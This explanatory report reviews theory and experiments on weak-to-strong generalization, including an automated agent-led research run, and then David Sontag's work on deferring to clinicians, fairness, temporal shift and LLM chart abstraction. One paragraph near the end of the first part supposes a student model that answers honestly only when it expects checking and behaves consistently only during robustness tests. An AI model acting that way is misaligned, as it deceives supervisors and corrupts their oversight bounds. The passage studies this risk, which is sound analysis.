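Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain weak-to-strong generalization partly through regularization, a penalty that keeps a model simple. If the teacher had too little of it and fitted noise in its own training data, a more heavily regularized student can smooth out that noise. They also describe cases where the student's penalty suits the task better than the teacher's, and cases where the student learns easy features from the teacher and combines them with harder ones it already has from pretraining.

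Shin, Cooper and Sala (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, look for an explanation in the data instead. Some examples contain both an easy pattern that the teacher recognises and a hard one that only the student can learn. For instance, a review might call a film "incredible" and also praise it in subtler ways. The teacher uses the easy pattern to label the review, and the student learns the hard pattern from the labelled review. The student can then classify reviews that contain only subtle praise. The overlap density is the share of examples that contain both patterns.

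| Account | What separates student from teacher | Main assumptions | Prediction | What one can measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | Student treats similar examples alike | Expansion; teacher mostly right in each class | Correction when c is high and weak error low | Weak error and robustness; α and c need true labels |
| Charikar and colleagues | Better representation of the data | Squared error; convex set containing the truth | Gain of at least the misfit | Misfit, without true labels |
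| Wu and Sahai | Student's features and many parameters | Idealised Gaussian data | Success or random guessing | Quantities in the mathematical model |
| Moniri and Hassani | Regularization or pretrained features | Simple regression and feature-learning models | Gain when the student offsets the teacher's weaknesses | Regularization strength and test error |
| Shin and colleagues | Ability to learn hard patterns | Easy and hard patterns occur together | More gain with more overlap | Overlap density, estimated by an algorithm |

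Most of these explanations could be true at once. Pretraining may give a student features under which similar texts get similar labels, the robustness that Lang and colleagues assume. But pretraining doesn't seem to be essential. Medvedev and colleagues (2025) proved that weak-to-strong generalization can occur in random feature networks, small networks in which training adjusts only the top layer. The main difference between their student and its teacher is that the student is larger, and its training has to be stopped early.

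Stopping training early matters in other accounts too. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies how a simple image network teaches a more flexible one. When data are plentiful, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training, but further training can undo some of the improvement. The same student may therefore meet Lang and colleagues' conditions at one point in training and violate them later.

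### Theory and tests from 2026

Recent theory has mostly made the conditions for success more exact. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) breaks the correct function into components of increasing complexity. In two of the cases it covers, the student beats its teacher if and only if the components above a certain level are negligible compared with the teacher's error. Similarly, when no available student is exactly right, Charikar and colleagues' guarantee gets weaker as the best available student gets further from the truth.

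*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports the idea that weak labels bring out what a model already knows. It proves that a student can learn the feature needed for one task from weak labels while keeping its pretrained knowledge of other tasks. The student surpasses the teacher because it still knows those other tasks, but the teacher's errors limit how accurately it learns the new feature. Lang and colleagues instead ask whether the student corrects the teacher's mistakes on the task itself.

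A third result concerns spurious correlations, as when a photo classifier recognises camels by the sand around them. Camels on grass are then a minority group for which the shortcut fails. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2026) finds that the student gains if this group makes up the same share of the teacher's training data as of the data the teacher labels for the student. If the shares differ, the gain falls with the square of the difference and can disappear. For expansion, this means that a value of c measured on one population may not hold on another.

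A recent experiment tested training methods rather than theories. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), had AI agents search for better ways to train a strong model on a weak one's labels. The strong model was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and the weak one was an older model with half a billion. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23 per cent of the performance gap on a chat dataset. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, recovered 97 per cent after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

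The 97 per cent figure shows that a small model's labels can bring out nearly all of a somewhat larger model's ability, at least when someone can measure the results. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the agents had access to an evaluation server. Computing the recovered gap requires true labels, which nobody would have for a task beyond human judgement. The winning method also brought no statistically significant improvement on a production version of Claude Sonnet, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's Claude AARs Hit 0.97*. The reported results don't include c, so they neither support nor undermine the expansion theory.

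### What carries over to people supervising stronger AI?

If people are the teacher, the theorems don't limit the student to human accuracy. But the theorems apply only if the teacher is right on more than half of the covered examples in each class, and high overall accuracy doesn't ensure this. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 programs, 20 of which have a hidden flaw, and catch 8 of the 20 with no false alarms. They are right 98.8 per cent of the time, yet they mislabel 60 per cent of the flawed programs. A student that treats similar programs alike would then fit its training labels best by calling all 20 safe, so its robustness would spread the reviewers' mistake to the 8 flawed programs they caught.

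Supervisors could measure some of what the theorems require by counting how often the student disagrees with them and by rewording questions to see whether its answers change. They could not measure their own error rate or c without knowing the right answers. They might estimate both on easier problems they can check, but would then have to assume the values hold for harder ones.

*Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), an essay on the forum site GreaterWrong that shares its title with the OpenAI paper, argues that the method must fail if the gap between the models grows large enough, because a very strong student with enough data should learn to predict its teacher's mistakes. Its author cites the theory of Lang and colleagues but admits not having absorbed the technical arguments. The objection is still consistent with that theory, whose guarantee disappears when the student can copy its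 teacher. How large the gap has to be is an empirical question. Exact imitation can be hard even for a much stronger model, and the essay compares it to emulating old game consoles, which takes a powerful computer to do faithfully.

The essay also argues that human performance is probably the ceiling if weak labels only draw out behaviour already present in the pretraining data. That limit comes from the elicitation account, not the expansion theorems. Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that plain training on weak labels also has limits in their model, and showed that having the strong model refine the labels first could overcome them. A year later, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, found that both approaches leave some error that can't be removed.

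Another option is to improve the supervisor. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses arguments between strong models to help a weak model judge their answers. Its first author is Hao Lang, not Hunter Lang, although both are often cited as "Lang et al."

The theory does not yet cover reward modelling, where OpenAI's results were weakest. The theorems are about classifying examples, while a reward model compares answers. Lang and colleagues name extending the theory to reward modelling as future work.

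The theorems also don't model a student that behaves strategically, for instance by answering honestly only when it expects people to check. In principle they would still apply to such a student, since they concern only its answers. If a checked question and an unchecked one are neighbours and the student answers them differently, it isn't robust there, and the bound gets worse. But this robustness is hard to measure, because a student that can recognise a robustness test could answer consistently during the test and differently afterwards. The supervisors would then compute a misleadingly good bound.

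## When does Sontag think a medical AI system can be relied on?

In his papers and interviews, Sontag treats reliability as something to establish for particular cases at a particular hospital and then keep checking. A model that is accurate on average may still do worse than a clinician on some patients. Learning to defer means training a model together with a rule that decides which cases go to a human expert. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a method for training the two as one system.

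Suppose two kinds of patient are equally common. A model diagnoses the first kind correctly 98 per cent of the time and the second kind 60 per cent, while a clinician is right 85 per cent of the time with either kind. Alone, the model would be right 79 per cent of the time. If it diagnoses the first kind and passes the second to the clinician, 91.5 per cent of the diagnoses will be correct.

Write h(x) for the model's diagnosis of patient x, m for the clinician's and y for the correct one, and let r(x) = 1 when the rule defers. The joint objective is to minimise the share of wrong final decisions:

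P(h(x) ≠ y and r(x) = 0) + P(m ≠ y and r(x) = 1).

In the example, this is 1 + 7.5 = 8.5 per cent. The best possible rule defers to the clinician whenever the clinician is at least as likely as the model to be right about that patient. The clinician may have information that the model lacks, so the rule has to predict from x alone when that information will matter.

The obvious approach is to train one model to diagnose everyone and, separately, a second to predict when the clinician will be right. Each case then goes to either the first model or the clinician, whichever looks more likely to be correct. This works with unlimited data and sufficiently flexible models, but when these are limited, the first model is partly fitted to patients whom the clinician will end up diagnosing. In the example, retraining might raise its accuracy on the first kind of patient to 99 per cent and lower it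 on the second to 50. The new model is less accurate on its own, at 74.5 per cent, but reaches 92 per cent with the clinician.

Counting mistakes directly makes for a very hard optimisation problem, so Mozannar and Sontag use a smoother substitute. They treat "defer" as one more answer the network can give. If p is the probability the network assigns to an answer, the training loss for one patient is

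−log p(correct diagnosis) − [clinician right] × log p(defer),

where the bracket is 1 if the clinician was right and 0 otherwise. Their main theorem shows that this loss is consistent: whatever minimises it also makes the fewest wrong decisions, provided the network can represent any function. Take a patient who has pneumonia with probability 0.7, and a clinician who is right about such patients with probability 0.8. The loss is lowest when the network gives pneumonia 0.7/1.8, or 0.39, no pneumonia 0.17, and "defer" 0.44. The network defers, as it should.

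The proviso matters because limited models were the reason for training jointly. When Mozannar and Sontag simulated that situation with linear classifiers, the loss above only matched separate training. A variant that skips the diagnosis on cases the expert gets right was 6.4 points more accurate on average, but the theorem doesn't cover that variant.

Joint training had a clearer advantage when data was scarce. On a photo-sorting task with 2,000 training images, it reached 70.1 per cent, against 62.3 for separate training. Most of the experts in these tests were simulated, including the radiologist in the chest X-ray experiment, whose accuracy depended only on whether the image showed a support device such as a tube. Real radiologists' mistakes are probably harder to predict. The test that came closest to using real people relied on photo labels from crowd workers. The joint system scored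 96.3 per cent on it, compared with 95.1 for the separately trained system and 95.2 for an average worker. Researchers are still extending the method, for instance in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026).

### When a person has the last word

Legal and accountability rules may require a person to make the final decision, and that person then has to know when to trust the model. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to teach this to crowd workers with nine selected examples. The workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages with help from a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. After each example, they saw the correct answer and wrote down a lesson about when to use the AI.

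Teaching made almost no difference overall. The 50 taught workers scored 58.2 on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words, and 50 untaught workers scored 57.6. The untaught workers had an advantage, though, because they saw the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Taught workers did better on questions they answered themselves, but handed the AI more questions that it got wrong. The 25 taught workers who wrote down the right lessons scored 62.8, and the other 25 scored 53.5. The lessons may have caused this difference, or the more careful workers may have been better at both parts of the task.

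### Errors that fall on one group

Adding an expert can also make a system less fair. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, on detecting offensive tweets, the gap in false alarm rates between tweets in African American English and other tweets was 23 percentage points for the model and 3 points for the simulated expert. A system that combined them by comparing confidence had a gap of 45 points, and joint training did not reduce it significantly.

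The remedy for such a gap depends on its cause. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split each group's error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make, because the available data don't determine the outcome. Bias is the error from using a type of model that can't fit the group's true pattern. Variance is the error from learning from one particular limited sample. The gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. The figures in this invented case are error rates in per cent.

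| Part of the error | Group A | Group B | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 5 | 6 | Measure more about each patient |
| Bias | 3 | 3 | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | 2 | 9 | Collect more training examples |
| Total | 10 | 18 | |

Seven of the eight points come from variance, so the hospital should collect more records from group B. Many fairness methods instead constrain the model until the groups' error rates match, which can make predictions worse for the better-served group. Chen and colleagues object to this in medicine. They also proved that if noise differs between groups, no model can be expected to close the gap unless it gets new information or adds error of its own.

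In a test on predicting income from census data, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men and women in missed high earners by 40 per cent. A model predicting death in hospital from the notes of 25,879 intensive care patients had error rates between 12 and 30 per cent for cancer patients, depending on their ethnic group. The ends of that range are uncertain, since the smallest group had only about 570 patients, and only some of them had cancer. The decomposition is also hard to measure. Resampling the training data gives an estimate of variance, but separating bias from noise requires further assumptions.

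### Models that go out of date

A model that passes every test at launch may fail later. In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) measured how often this happens, using records of more than 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They trained one model on last year's data and another on this year's, then compared both on this year's patients. If the newer model was significantly better, the task had shifted.

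They ran 1,010 such comparisons, covering 242 diagnoses, laboratory results and procedures between 2015 and 2020. For the population as a whole, 98 tasks, or 9.7 per cent, had shifted, and 62 of those were in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted ordinary care. But in 93 per cent of tasks the researchers found some group of patients for whom the old model had fallen behind. That figure needs care because an algorithm searched for the groups where the old model did worst. The algorithm could also use the outcome itself to define the groups, so a hospital would not always know in advance which patients belonged to one.

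Some shifts had little to do with patients' health. When laboratories changed the formula for estimating kidney function, a model trained on the old measurement seemed to fail because the result now appeared under another name. Merging the versions into one outcome fixed this. A shift that was harder to fix came when Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, changed what it would pay for. Inpatient consultations for people with heart failure fell from 7.5 to 1.8 per cent, and heart failure stopped being a good predictor of a consultation.

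Ji and colleagues tested whether a hospital could notice such problems by watching for a drop in its model's score from one year to the next. This check missed 61 of the 98 shifted tasks and flagged 35 tasks where a new model would have been no better. Their own method, however, can be used only in retrospect, once the outcomes are known.

### Language models that read charts

Sontag's recent work uses language models to answer questions about patients from their records. As head of Layer Health, he has a commercial interest in the results. On the podcast Impact AI, he said that his group's earlier models often failed in another department of the same hospital, and that large language models solved this problem.

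The research behind that view was done with an earlier generation of models. *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors*, which Sontag wrote with Monica Agrawal and others in 2022, is about extracting facts from clinical text with only a few examples. Co-LLM, an algorithm from 2024, helps a general-purpose model work with an expert model by combining the best parts of both answers, according to MIT CSAIL. It resembles learning to defer, except that the model defers to a second model instead of a clinician.

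One test of Layer Health's software, Distill, took place at the American Cancer Society, which follows about 300,000 people in a long-term study and collects the medical records of those who develop cancer. The software had to find seven facts in breast cancer records, including which breast was affected, whether drug treatment came before surgery, and the dates of key procedures (American Cancer Society, 2025). The researchers used 200 records to develop the system and another 100 to test it. Accuracy on the test records ranged from 94 to 100 per cent across the seven facts, and the society reported that this matched or exceeded the accuracy of people extracting the information by hand. The software finished the test set within a day.

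A hundred records is a small test. If all of them are used to measure accuracy on a given fact, a score of 94 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 87 to 98 per cent, and a perfect score doesn't rule out an error rate of 3 per cent. MedCity News' *How the American Cancer Society Is Using LLMs to Accelerate Research* (2025) gives a slightly different result, 95 to 100 per cent on 200 charts. If those were the 200 development records, the figure from the separate test set is the better guide.

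The evaluation was not independent. A Cancer Society scientist led it, and one of the society's data specialists settled disagreements between software and humans during development. But Sontag and two of his co-founders co-wrote the conference abstract, *Efficiently and automatically abstract cancer medical records* (Nelson, Agrawal and colleagues). The society had signed a multi-year agreement with the company the month before it announced the results.

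Sontag described the comparison in Healthcare Innovation's *Layer Health's AI Chart Review Driving Clinical Research, Registries*. The company submitted its answers without knowing the society's, and the society then adjudicated the differences. "AI is not perfect, and we did make mistakes," he said, adding that the human abstractors had too. Adjudicating the differences is fairer than counting every disagreement against the software, but nobody re-examines the answers on which the software and the human agree, so any mistake they share counts as correct.

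Human records are fallible. In radiation oncology, *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* reports that a language model matched the routinely recorded answer 83.8 per cent of the time on test data. When reviewers went back to the notes, they found that about 7.5 per cent of the routine answers were wrong. A hospital that scored a model only against its old data would therefore mark some correct answers as wrong.

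Some questions don't have one obvious answer. On Impact AI, Sontag gives the example of the date of a cancer diagnosis, which could mean the day of the biopsy or the day the result came back. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026), a multi-site study, classifies ambiguity in this kind of registry work.

A larger study from outside Sontag's group supports the general approach, though it didn't test his product. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), by researchers at Brown University and its affiliated hospitals, compared how well 22 models extracted eight variables from 2,416 reports of procedures on the blood vessels of the brain, from three hospitals. Experts reviewed the cases where predictions differed. Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, did better than staff without clinical training on seven of the eight variables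 and about as well as junior medical students. That is a lower standard than the trained nurses who usually fill in registries would set, but newer models may well meet a higher one.

Layer Health itself makes stronger claims. It says its system matched or exceeded human performance on 40 variables across four cancer types, and it advertises "better than human performance" and time savings of more than 65 per cent. These are marketing statements and deserve less weight than the Cancer Society's figures.

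### How Sontag says he checks his own product

When it introduced itself, Layer Health wrote that "AI will make mistakes" and promised to show customers the evidence for every prediction. This is necessary because the software has so many questions to answer. Sontag told Impact AI that one surgical registry has about 300 questions per patient. Even 99 per cent accuracy would mean an average of three wrong answers per patient. The software therefore fills in a first draft, and trained nurses confirm or reject each answer after looking at the passages it came from.

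Sontag said that before launch, the company runs its models on a hospital's past registry data, often five years or more, and looks for places where they do badly. He expects performance to differ more by clinical factors, such as the type of surgery or the particular hospital within a group, than by race or age. Examining those clinical differences can then reveal demographic ones, he said. For common questions such as cancer stage, the company relies partly on earlier tests at other sites and does a smaller check at each new one.

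After launch, a sudden rise in rejected answers would suggest that the data have shifted. But a nurse who sees the software's answer first may accept it too readily, so the rejection rate could stay low even as errors increased. Sontag therefore proposes having experts at willing hospitals answer a small random sample of questions without the AI's help. This is the most convincing part of his procedure, since it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake. But the sample has to be large enough. Among 100 questions, a rise in the error rate from 2 to 5 per cent means only three more mistakes, which could easily be chance. And since Ji and colleagues found most shifts only within subgroups, a hospital would need enough of these blind answers for each important group of patients.

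The company also logs which version of a model produced each answer and tells customers about major changes. Outside researchers have less information. Sontag said on the podcast that the company had not published any of its models for reasoning across a patient's whole record, because it was concentrating on the product.

Sontag told Healthcare Innovation that the company chose to start with registries and move towards bedside decisions later because safe deployment depends on validation and on checks and balances. His group had earlier deployed an early-warning algorithm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at a Boston hospital. They concluded that slightly better predictions mattered much less than whether clinicians acted on them. He thinks clinicians are usually good at choosing a diagnosis and treatment once they have the right information, so the software should find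 it for them.

Sontag does not discuss catastrophic AI risk or take a position on AI regulation in these interviews and company statements.
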